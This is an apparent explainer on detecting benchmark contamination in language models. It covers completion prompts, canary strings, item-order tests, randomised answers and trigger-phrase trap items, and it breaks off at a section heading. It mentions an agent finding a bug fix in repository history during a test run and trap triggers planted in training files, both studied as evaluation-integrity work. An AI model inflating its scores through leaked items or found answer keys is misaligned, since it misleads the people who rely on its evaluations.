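# Contamination tests supplied by benchmark creators, and what they change in reported language model scores

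## What is benchmark contamination, and how can a prompt reveal it?

A benchmark is a standardized test for language models. It has a set of questions or tasks, called items, each with a reference answer, and a rule for marking the replies. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. MATH-500, for example, holds 500 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. Claims that one model is better than another are usually based on scores like these.

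Three parties produce or check such a score. The benchmark creator writes or collects the items and releases them. The model developer chooses the training data, trains the model and often publishes the score. An outside tester, who built neither the benchmark nor the model, has to work out whether the score means what it seems to mean.

A benchmark score measures a model's ability only if the model has not seen the test items before. Developers train language models on text collected from the web, and creators usually put their benchmarks there. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes early cases in which benchmark items ended up in training data. C4, a web corpus used to train several models, contained the test portions of several benchmarks, copied from GitHub. A bug in a filtering script let benchmark items into GPT-3's training data. OpenAI later reported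 that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had accidentally been included in a model's training set, and it stopped evaluating the model on that benchmark.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a benchmark's answers by a route other than the ability being tested. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the result to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. Nobody can tell from the score which student had the key.

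Researchers disagree about how broadly to define contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count a leak only if it gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. This definition excludes practice on similar tasks and generally excludes exposure to the questions without their answers, though both tend to raise scores. Sainz and colleagues use a broader definition that includes cases where the model has been exposed to only the underlying text, or the guidelines given to human annotators.

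A contamination test is a procedure that looks for signs of contamination, often a prompt with a rule for interpreting the model's reply. A benchmark's creators can release one with the benchmark (a creator-supplied test), or someone else can devise one later (a retrospective test). How much either kind can help make scores comparable depends on what a prompt can detect.

### Five routes

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which an answer can reach a model. The simplest is the direct route, where the training data contains the item itself, for example when a web crawl picks up a public benchmark file. A paraphrase or translation of the item also counts as direct, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it.

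Derivative contamination occurs when a model has trained on the documents used to write a benchmark's items. For example, a team might write a private clinical-genomics benchmark from published case reports. Even if the items never leak, the reports are on the web, and a model can recall the association that each one describes. Temporal contamination occurs when an item asks a model to predict an outcome that became known before the model's training data ends. For example, an item might give older evidence and ask the model to predict which gene causes a disease, when its training data runs past the date of the gene's discovery.

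Distributional contamination comes from common patterns in the training data, not from any particular test item. For example, a creator may write a new word problem whose template is so common in that data that the model can follow it without the intended reasoning. The model may then fail if someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Acquired contamination happens during the test run. An agent (a model that can use tools) that is supposed to fix a software bug may search the repository's version history and find the commit that fixed it.

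The scheme's main point is that keeping a benchmark private closes only the direct route. The distributional route is the most debatable of the five, since Palavalli and colleagues would presumably count much of it as legitimate practice. Angulo and colleagues set no universal threshold for it. They ask whoever reports the score to fix a family of harmless changes in advance and publish the scores on both the original and the changed items. Acquired contamination is specific to a single run, so no creator can rule it out at release. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose therefore accompanies the score.

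Prompts that ask a model to recite an item test for direct contamination, in which the item itself was in the training data. They miss models that were trained only on the case reports or learned only the template, because those models have no item text to recite.

### A worked prompt

The most familiar test of this kind is partial-prompt completion, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a benchmark item and checks whether it supplies the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this clearly, though with models that are now old.

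The researchers took a problem from MATH-500 and kept only the first 40% of it: "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". They gave the models this fragment as raw text, with no instruction or chat formatting, and used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the benchmark, and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B turned the fragment into a multiple-choice question about the divisors of n and answered that.

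The tester then needs a match rule for how much of the item the model must reproduce before the item counts as leaked. Under exact match, the model must reproduce the whole missing part, apart from trivial formatting differences. A looser rule flags the item if the output scores above a threshold, such as 0.75, on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

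A single completed item is weak evidence of contamination, because the model may have guessed it. Wu and colleagues therefore tested all of MATH-500, giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, and Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Both scored zero on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which neither model could have seen. The result is persuasive because a model that was merely good at guessing how mathematics problems end should have completed some of the new ones too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the partial MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% of the new ones.

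Completing a question shows that a model has memorized the question, but its training data may not have included the answer, which the narrower definition of contamination requires. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test that addresses this problem and the concern that the prompt itself gives away part of the item. The tester gives a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and one new item, then lets it keep generating text after it answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble". An item counted as leaked only if both the question and the reference answer appeared in full. By this measure, 96.3% of HumanEval leaked from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, compared with 9.1% from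 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

### What the tester needs access to

Both procedures need only text replies, so in principle anyone who can query a model can run them. This is a big advantage because the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data.

A tester who can also read token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token, can detect more memorization than one who sees only text replies. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a passage gives the probability that the model would produce the whole passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure how much of certain books a model had memorized. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts,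 far more than any tester could make. Even so small a probability can be good evidence of memorization if comparable text that the model has never seen has an even lower one. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a tester limited to text replies would recover only 12.3% of the book word for word with 100,000 attempts per passage.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same gap under controlled conditions by planting passages in the training data of their own models. In one 8-billion-parameter model, probabilities distinguished Wikipedia passages planted four times from unseen ones, but word-for-word recitation showed no difference until passages were planted sixteen times. Probabilities can also fail to show whether a model has seen a text. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, cites earlier work in which tests for whether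 a text was in the training data performed near chance once the seen and unseen texts were properly matched.

A tester who has the training data can search it for the benchmark items. This gives the most direct evidence of exposure, but only the developer and outsiders studying the few models with public training data can do it. Anand searched the training data of one such model, OLMo 2, for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found matches for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to contain such a stretch. Searches for matching strings miss reworded items, which can still raise scores when a model trains on them. Angulo and colleagues cite a case in which training on rephrased items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's performance to the level of GPT-4.

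### Exposure, recitation and inflation

Reports of contamination often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that the model saw an item, that it can recite the item, and that its score is higher as a result.

A model can see a text in training and still be unable to recite it. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Exposure also does not always raise the score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing from zero to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, the larger collection of competition problems. With up to about ten copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, but at around a hundred, scores jumped to the ceiling. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems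 or changed the numbers, which shows that it came entirely from recall.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. The two results are probably compatible. Their benchmarks need only a short answer or a choice between options, while a MATH problem requires the model to write out a whole solution without straying from it. Their models were also larger, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, compared with at most 344 million in the other study. The number of copies at which exposure starts to matter is therefore not fixed, and a tester who finds that an item was in the training data still does not know how it affected the score.

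The effect of contamination on scores can also change during training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two test sets near the start of a further round of pretraining. Scores jumped at first, then fell until the contaminated and clean models were nearly level. After further training on clean data for the same tasks, the contaminated models again scored higher, in almost every case by more than two percentage points. Part of that advantage may have been real skill, since the models given reinforcement learning also did better on related benchmarks that had not leaked.

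Researchers can measure score inflation most easily when they control the training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares one copy of a model fine-tuned on clean data with another fine-tuned on a mixture that included six benchmarks, each three times. The average score was 42.47% for the clean copy and 53.27% for the contaminated one, but the gain varied by benchmark. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 21.67% to 40%, while on AMC23 it did not change. An outside tester has no clean copy for comparison. If the model recites benchmark items, the tester can identify those items as suspect but can't tell how many the model would have solved anyway.

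### False positives and missed cases

A false positive occurs when a test marks an unexposed model or item as exposed, usually because the text is predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a list of American presidents with their terms of office, or a run of weekdays with dates, which a model can continue word for word because only one continuation makes sense.

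Benchmark items can be just as predictable near the end. Anand ran partial-prompt completion on seven models with problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. With 80% of each problem in the prompt, exact match flagged 8.6% of all cases and 6.2% of those from 2026, whose problems are newer than every model in the study. Many AIME problems end with a short request like "Find m+n", which is all that is left to complete at that point. With 40% or 60% of the problem in the prompt, exact match produced no false positives. False matches can also arise on WinoGrande, whose items come as nearly identical twin sentences. A model that has just read one twin may produce the other, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* sets aside the matches it found there.

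The remedy is to run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues did so with Wikipedia passages. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent recitation was not evidence of memory. With fifty tokens to supply, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer completions are more reliable evidence but much rarer.

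Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody has a list of what the test should have found. Some models also refuse to do the test. The paper on *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark that combines text and images, reports a completion test in which GPT-5-Mini refused at least 99.6% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro about 95%. The paper takes the lack of faithful completions as a sign that simple memorization does not drive the scores. For these two models, it is almost no evidence of that, because they refused nearly every time.

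Other models may still benefit from having seen a benchmark even though they can no longer recite it. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, the family that recited so much of MATH-500. The new models recalled at most 3.4% of the problems. Whether their scores still benefit from the earlier exposure is unknown, and Anand calls the result consistent with missed contamination, not proof of it. Sainz and colleagues speculated in 2023 that a model gains nothing from having seen a benchmark it cannot recite. That is risky to assume, because the advantage in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments shrank and then returned. Angulo and colleagues therefore call detection a floor, meaning that it can reveal contamination but cannot rule it out.

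Any match rule trades false positives against missed cases. A rule that requires a long, exact completion will wrongly flag few models, but it will miss paraphrased and partly remembered items. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers on memorization have generally preferred to miss cases because they consider a false accusation the worse mistake. That preference makes sense in a dispute over copyright or privacy, but it is less clearly right for a leaderboard, where a missed case can leave an inflated score in first place.

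## What tests can creators build into a benchmark?

A model that completes 5% of a benchmark's items may have seen them or may have guessed well. To tell which, a tester needs to know how often guessing succeeds. If creators make a random choice before release, such as drawing a random string or shuffling the items, a model that has never seen the benchmark can match that choice only by chance, and anyone can calculate the probability of a match. Canary strings, item order and randomised answers all use a random choice in this way. Completion prompts do not, so they need comparison items that no model can have seen.

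### A canary string and a rank test

A canary string is a unique random string that creators put in a benchmark's files. Developers can remove every file that contains it from their training data, and testers can check whether a model recognises it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, the collection of tasks that leaked into OpenAI's training data. BIG-bench's canary is a GUID (globally unique identifier), a long string of hexadecimal digits.

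BIG-bench also includes a task called training_on_test_set, which uses the canary as a contamination test. According to Google's list of BIG-bench tasks, it compares the probability a model assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to other GUIDs. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes both a canary and a task of this kind among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark.

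A rank test is a simple way to get a false positive rate from this comparison. The tester generates 999 random strings in the same format as the canary, puts each one after the words that introduce the canary in the benchmark's files, and records the probability the model assigns to it. If the model was not trained on the canary, the real string is equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first (p = 0.001). If k of the random strings score at least as high as the real one, p = (k + 1)/1,000. Some strings get higher probabilities than others, for example because they break into fewer tokens, but this does not bias the test because the creator drew the real string from the same pool.

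The idea is older than BIG-bench. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes planting the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small language model's training text. The trained model assigned that sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with any other number. A planted string can rank first even if the model would never write it out, so a rank test can detect exposure that asking the model to recite the string would miss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of how models memorise planted codes, ranks each code among 20,000 candidates and counts ties against the code, a conservative choice.

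The number of random strings matters when a tester checks many models. With a threshold of 0.001, a tester who checks 100 clean models has about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. A stricter threshold would reduce that risk but needs more strings, since 999 strings cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

The tester must also decide which tokens to count. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) compares several measures on models that had memorised canaries (planted strings) and were then fine-tuned further. In one case, the model still predicted the canary's digits almost as well as before, although its average loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) over 20 tokens rose by 0.222, which would suggest forgetting. The words before the canary accounted for 98% of that rise. In another case, the rate at which the model's output matched the canary rose from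 0 to 78% while the average loss kept getting worse. A creator should therefore fix the measure in advance and count only the random characters.

A positive result proves that text containing the canary was in the training data, but not that the benchmark items were. BIG-bench's creators wanted discussion of the benchmark to include the string, so the released models that can reproduce it may have been trained only on such discussion. Other benchmarks also reuse the string. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuit designs, puts BIG-bench's canary in every circuit file it releases. This makes sense for filtering, since developers may already search for that string, but a positive result could then come from BIG-bench, SGAnalog or another source. To support both filtering and contamination testing, a creator can include the shared string and a new one.

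A canary also doesn't cover a benchmark's source material. SGAnalog's circuits were already public on GitHub, without any canary. The benchmark partly makes up for this with a test that uses its own items. It removes internal names from the circuit drawings that models see, so a model that reproduces a missing name must have memorised it or looked it up.

The rank test requires token probabilities for text that the tester supplies. When only replies are available, a canary can still provide a weaker test. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which measures demographic bias in decisions by AI agents, scans every submitted transcript for its 28-character canary. The scan flags verbatim copies, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, and any passage at least 85% similar to the canary, which allows up to four single-character edits. It flagged none of 528 strings that models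 had generated from prompts without the canary, and the highest similarity was 30.8%. Given the sample size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

That estimate applies to ordinary output. It could be too low if someone asks a model for the canary, because only six of the 28 characters are random. The other 22 spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". If a model produced the readable part correctly and added six random hexadecimal digits, at least two of the digits would match about 5% of the time, which is enough to trigger the alarm. A fully random string would avoid this problem.

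Morla and colleagues put the same canary string in the public repository and in every private item. To distinguish a leak of the repository from a leak of the private items, they propose checking whether the model's developer had access to the repository, but using two different strings would be more reliable. They call the canary a tripwire rather than a contamination test, because a submitter might have pasted the repository into a prompt. Angulo and colleagues suggest planting canaries in the answer key, so that an agent that finds the key during a test run leaves evidence.

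### The order of the items

Like a canary string, the order of a benchmark's items can reveal whether a model was trained on the benchmark. If the creator shuffles the items before release, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this principle.

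The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. The test also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely to become the published one. If both hold, the probability that the model assigns to the items in their published order should have the same distribution as the probability it assigns to them in a random order. The simplest version is another rank test, in which the tester joins all the items into one long text, shuffles them m times and counts the k shuffled versions to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the original. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

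This version needs a lot of computation, because a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ would take about 10¹¹ shuffles. It also requires the published order to score higher than nearly every other order, and a model may give some orders higher scores for unrelated reasons, such as duplicate items appearing side by side.

Oren and colleagues therefore split the dataset into consecutive blocks, called shards. With 1,000 items and 50 shards, each shard has 20 items. For each shard i, the tester calculates

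sᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders).

If the model has never seen the dataset, these differences average to zero. A one-sided t-test checks whether their mean is above zero. For example, if the mean difference is 1 and the standard deviation across 50 shards is 3, then t = 1/(3/√50) ≈ 2.4 and p is about 0.01. A small preference that recurs across many shards can therefore give a clear result, even if no single shard is convincing.

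To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test did not detect sets that appeared once, which gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Sets that appeared ten or more times gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a follow-up experiment, the test detected some sets that appeared twice and became reliable at around four copies.

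They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks. The strongest sign of contamination was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with p = 0.001. They acknowledge that this is only borderline evidence because they made nearly 40 comparisons. The test is practical for open models, since checking 65 files with a 7-billion-parameter model took less than a day.

Oren and colleagues' results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, show why it matters that the creator shuffles the items. For 14 of the 57 files, the test flagged models that could not have seen the benchmark, probably because the items had never been in random order. They dropped those files and found weak signs of contamination in Llama 2 and Mistral, but the result no longer had a guaranteed false positive rate. They urge creators to shuffle their datasets and announce that they have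 done so. This takes almost no effort, and nobody else can do it convincingly once copies in the original order are online.

A positive result shows that the model trained on the file in its published order. This is more specific evidence than a canary, which the model could have seen in a blog post. The result does not show which items the model remembers or how much they raised its score. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that the test also cannot detect paraphrased items, items that appeared one at a time in the training data, or a copy of the dataset in a different format.

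### Completion prompts that name the dataset

Partial-prompt completion requires only text replies, so it can test models that the rank and order tests cannot. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) tried to standardise it. Their prompt, which they call a guided instruction, names the dataset and the split (its training, validation or test portion), then gives an item's label and the beginning of its text. For WNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt includes the first sentence of a pair and the instruction "Finish Sentence 2 as appeared in the dataset." A general instruction asks for the completion without naming the dataset.

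In their best match rule, the model completes ten random items from a split with greedy decoding (temperature 0). GPT-4 then compares each completion with the original, guided by examples of human judgements. The split counts as contaminated if at least one completion is exact or at least two are nearly exact. An alternative rule measures word overlap with the original and flags a split if the guided instruction produces significantly more overlap than the general one.

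The GPT-4 rule agreed with two human experts on all 14 splits when the model tested was GPT-4, and on 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. The ROUGE-L rule agreed on 13 and 7 splits, respectively. The experts judged completions by the same standard, one exact or two near-exact matches, and had no access to the training data. Their agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 can replace a human judge, but not that the verdicts about contamination were right. Better evidence for the verdicts comes from a small experiment in which Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets and then obtained at least one exact completion from each.

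The rule has no known false positive rate, which is a serious problem with small samples. If a clean model has a 1% chance of completing an item exactly by luck, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten items. At the 6.2% rate that Anand found on unseen AIME 2026 problems, a clean model would fail the ten-item rule nearly half the time.

One of Golchin and Surdeanu's own examples casts doubt on their argument that only contamination can explain better completions when the prompt names the dataset. GPT-4 was asked to continue a text in which a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits there. Under the guided instruction, which named the dataset as WNLI, GPT-4 produced "The cat waited at the top", an exact match. WNLI items typically replace a pronoun with the noun it might refer to, so a model that had learned this format from papers about WNLI could have written the same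 sentence without seeing the item.

A prompt with the wrong dataset name is a useful control. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) compares GPT-4's scores on two datasets of questions about document images when the prompt names the right dataset, a different one or none. The results were inconclusive but suggested that both datasets might have been in the training data. The most informative wrong name would be one from a dataset with the same format, because it would give the model the same help with style but no help with the items.

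When the missing text is long and unpredictable, an exact completion is strong evidence that the item was in the training data. It does not show that the model could produce the answer, since Golchin and Surdeanu's prompts supply the label. To test for leaked answers, a creator would need to leave the label out and require the model to produce it.

### Answers chosen at random

Creators can also change the answers so that no uncontaminated model can be expected to score above a known limit. *CapBencher*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, develops this idea. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2025) presented an earlier version in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*.

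A creator can start with the question "What is 3 times 6?" and add an instruction to randomly add or subtract 1. Both 17 and 19 are now correct, and the creator publishes one of them, chosen at random. A model that can multiply has a 50% chance of giving the published answer, even if it always adds 1. Across many such questions, a clean model's expected score is at most 50%, while a model that has memorised the published answers can score higher.

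The statistic is the ordinary benchmark score, so the test requires only text replies. On 500 items, a perfect but clean model would match 250 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11. Suppose a model matches 280, or 56%. The chance of at least 280 matches is

P(X ≥ 280) = Σ C(500, i) × 0.5⁵⁰⁰, summed from i = 280 to 500,

which is about 0.004. A less capable clean model would be even less likely to get there. To keep the false positive rate below 1%, the creator could set the threshold at 277 matches.

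Ishida and colleagues trained models on benchmarks that they had altered in this way and found that scores rose above 50%, far enough for the binomial test to detect. The test detected a 14-billion-parameter model after fewer passes over the data than a 3-billion-parameter one. It also detected models that had trained on translations of the items, most easily when the languages were similar. This is an advantage over canaries and item order, because translating an item does not change its answer. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly merged models and kept the versions that scored best on a private test set. Those scores also passed 50%, so the method can reveal overfitting to a leaderboard even when nobody has leaked the items.

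The altered benchmarks still ranked models in nearly the same order as the originals. Across nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.96, which means that about 98% of model pairs came out in the same order. Creators can lower the limit further, to 25%, by randomly adding 1, 5, 10 or 15 to the answer. This tends to reveal contamination after fewer passes over the data, but it also squeezes scores into a smaller range, so differences in ability become harder to see.

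The main weakness is that the test works best on models already near the limit, so a score under the limit is poor evidence that a weaker model is uncontaminated. For example, a model that can solve 60% of the original questions has an expected score of 30% on the altered benchmark, assuming its wrong answers never match by chance. If it has also memorised the published answers to 20% of the items, its expected score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. This is still below the limit, so the test does not flag the model, but doubling the score to estimate accuracy on the original questions gives 88% instead of 60%.

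*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds trap items to a benchmark. Each contains a trigger phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and every item with the same phrase lists the same randomly chosen option as its answer. A model trained on the file learns to choose that option whenever it sees the phrase, whatever the question. After one pass over a test set in which a tenth of the items were traps, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the trap answer 97.5% of the time, up from 9.2%.

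A single trigger is weak evidence, since a clean model that favours one option has a 1 in 10 chance of favouring the trap option on ten-option questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several triggers, each with its own random answer. The number of triggers that work on a clean model follows a binomial distribution, so with eight triggers and ten options, the chance that seven or more work is about 7 in 10 million. In their multiple-choice experiments with eight triggers, at least seven worked on every contaminated model and no more than one worked on any clean model. The contaminated models had trained directly on the test sets, which is easier to detect than a test file mixed into pretraining data.

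A positive result from either method shows that information about the published answers reached the model, which a canary or the order of the items cannot show. Trap items also leave the real questions and their scores unchanged. But the evaluator has to exclude the trap items from the score, and a developer can spot and remove them more easily than a random choice built into every answer.

### What has to be in place before release

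Creators have to put canaries, randomised answers and trap items in the files before anyone downloads them. They can add them to a later version, but copies of the original will stay online, and the new test won't detect a model that trained on one of those copies. Braun notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, which leaderboards rely on heavily, all lack a canary. Anyone can still run the order test on an old benchmark, but its false positive guarantee depends on the creator having set a random order at release.

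Anyone can write completion prompts after a benchmark is released, but a good set of control items is hard to supply later. Braun recommends that creators randomly set aside some of their items and publish them separately, or share them only with people who agree not to redistribute them. Because the selection is random, the public and withheld items differ only by chance. If a model completes far more of the public items, differences in style or difficulty are unlikely to be the reason.

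GSM1k shows how much harder it is to test for contamination after a benchmark has been released. Its creators commissioned 1,000 new arithmetic problems to resemble GSM8K, matching them on human success rates, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Braun points out that the gap could be due to memorised items, or to the new problems being harder in some way that nobody measured.

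A creator who withholds test items could change them after seeing the results. To guard against this, Morla and colleagues publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the file containing AgentFairBench's private items. An outside tester can later use the hash to check that the items have not changed, without having seen them in advance. The private set has 36 profiles, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty as the original public set.

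### What a complete release specifies

The first version of the AgentFairBench paper named a canary but left testers to decide whether a submission had reproduced it. Two testers could have searched the same transcript and reached different verdicts if one required an exact copy and the other accepted a close one. Morla and colleagues fixed this in a later version with the 85% rule.

For a completion test, the release should contain the exact prompts, including any system message, and a list of the items to use. It should also state how much of each item to show and whether to send it as raw text or as a chat message. For a canary test, it should give the text that comes before the string and the number of random strings. For an order test, it should give the way to join the items and the number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues fixed their numbers of shards and shuffles across experiments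 so that they could not pick the settings that gave the best p-value.

Decoding settings need the same precision. When Morla and colleagues sent identical requests to an open model, it repeated its numerical score 98% of the time at temperature 0 and 27% of the time at temperature 1. Three commercial models that they reached through an interface with no temperature setting repeated their scores only 35% to 56% of the time. A single completion from such a model depends partly on chance, so the specification should require a fixed number of attempts and explain how to combine them. Counting an item as leaked if any attempt succeeds gives a higher leak rate than requiring most attempts to succeed.

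Another tester should be able to run the match rule years later. Morla and colleagues' rule allows this because it compares characters. Golchin and Surdeanu's rule relies on GPT-4's judgement, so nobody can repeat it exactly once OpenAI withdraws the version they used. If creators need a language model to judge matches, they should choose one with downloadable weights and publish the prompt.

Creators should use the control items to set the threshold. Suppose a clean model completes 5% of the controls by chance. In a test of 100 public items, it would complete 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable threshold for a false positive rate below 1%. A threshold of one exact match in a test of ten items would be a poor choice, because a clean model would reach it 40% of the time. Creators need enough controls to estimate the 5% reliably, and they should set a stricter threshold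 if they will test many models.

Control items are also the part of the release most likely to become unusable over time. Items protected by being newer than one model's training data lose that protection with the next model. SGAnalog records the date of every circuit so that users can identify the newer ones, but its fixed set already contains none newer than Claude Opus 5's training cutoff. Withheld items last longer, though each test on a commercial model sends them to the developer's servers. A creator can make them last longer still by dividing them into batches, using one batch at a time and retiring it after a set number of tests.

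## Why should the creators be the ones to supply the test?

Writing a test to that standard takes time, and outsiders could do much of the work. Five claims support asking creators to do it. Creators know things about the benchmark that nobody else does. Some tests work only if someone builds them into the benchmark before release. A method fixed in advance leaves testers less room to choose a convenient one, a single test applies the same method to every model, and the test has to be designed only once. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and some support asking creators for less than a complete test.

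### What creators know

Creators know where each item came from, how they ordered the items and which ones they left out. The unreleased items matter most because they can serve as a reference set for detecting contamination. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examines several detection methods under realistic conditions, with small benchmarks and models that have gone through several stages of training. One method, LLM dataset inference, combines many weak signals from individual items to compare the benchmark with a reference set. It could still detect exposure on a dataset as small as a typical benchmark, but only with reference items that the model had not been trained on and that closely resembled the benchmark's own. There was too little data for a variant of the method to generate reliable synthetic reference items.

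Outsiders rarely have suitable reference items, as *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) also notes. A common substitute is text newer than the model, which tends to differ in topic and style. Braun cites earlier work on several widely used collections of texts split by date into "seen" and "unseen" groups. A classifier could tell the two groups apart without access to the language model. A contamination test can therefore look accurate on such a collection without detecting any memorization.

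Creators have less of an advantage when they did not write the items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included model-generated data. A creator who repackages an older dataset usually has no unreleased items from it, and copies in the original order are already online. A creator who generates items with a language model may not know what that model copied from its training data.

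Creators can also publish much of what they know. Braun asks them to document how they built the benchmark in enough detail for anyone to check whether a proposed reference set resembles it. Their knowledge is therefore a better reason to ask them for documentation and reserved items than to insist that they write the prompts themselves.

### What has to happen before release

The claim about timing is the strongest of the five, because canaries, randomised answers and trap items have to be planted before release, regardless of anyone's skill or honesty. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* describes a data owner who marks a dataset before release and an auditor, who can be a different person, who later looks for signs of the mark in a trained model. By the same logic, a benchmark's creator has to plant the mark and publish instructions for finding it, but anyone with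 the right access can run the test.

Creators should put more than one kind of mark in a benchmark. For example, the order test fails if a developer shuffles the dataset before training, but a canary or a randomised answer would still work. Timing is not a reason for creators to supply completion prompts, however, because outsiders can write them at any time.

### Less room to choose a method

Suppose a tester can choose among five independent contamination tests, each with a false positive rate of 5%. A clean model will fail at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each test detects a contaminated model 60% of the time, such a model will pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Real tests overlap, so both probabilities would probably be lower, but a tester who can choose a test after seeing the results can still bias the verdict in either direction.

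Choices within a single test can matter just as much. Braun's method trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish benchmark items from reference items. In simulations without contamination, one way of reporting the result produced false positive rates from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the analyst's control set. On real models, Braun obtained one nominally significant result (p = 0.0075), which an analyst who stopped there could have reported as contamination. The p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline.

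Agreeing on a test in advance matters most when a positive result has consequences. Reuel and colleagues quote the rules of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, which require publishers to retract results if benchmark data turns out to have been in the training data. Offenders can be permanently banned. A developer facing these penalties could reasonably object to a test chosen after the score was known.

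A written procedure helps only if people interpret it the same way. Angulo and colleagues gave two outside coders a fixed manual for recording how documents dealt with the five types of contamination. The coders' agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the variables. A single coder who repeated the task reached 0.84 against their own first attempt. Many of the disagreements were about whether a question applied. Running a script takes less judgement than classifying documents, so creators can avoid most of this problem by releasing their test as code.

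Fixing a test in advance can also lock in a mistake. In an earlier draft of the AgentFairBench paper, Morla and colleagues divided the spread of scores across six demographic groups by the difference between two runs, and took the result, about 2.4, as a sign of substantial disparity. But six values naturally spread more widely than two, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even when there is no disparity. They found the error and corrected it. Their mistake concerned fairness, but creators could make a similar one when they set a contamination threshold. They should number each version of a test, and testers should report which version they used.

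### One test for every model

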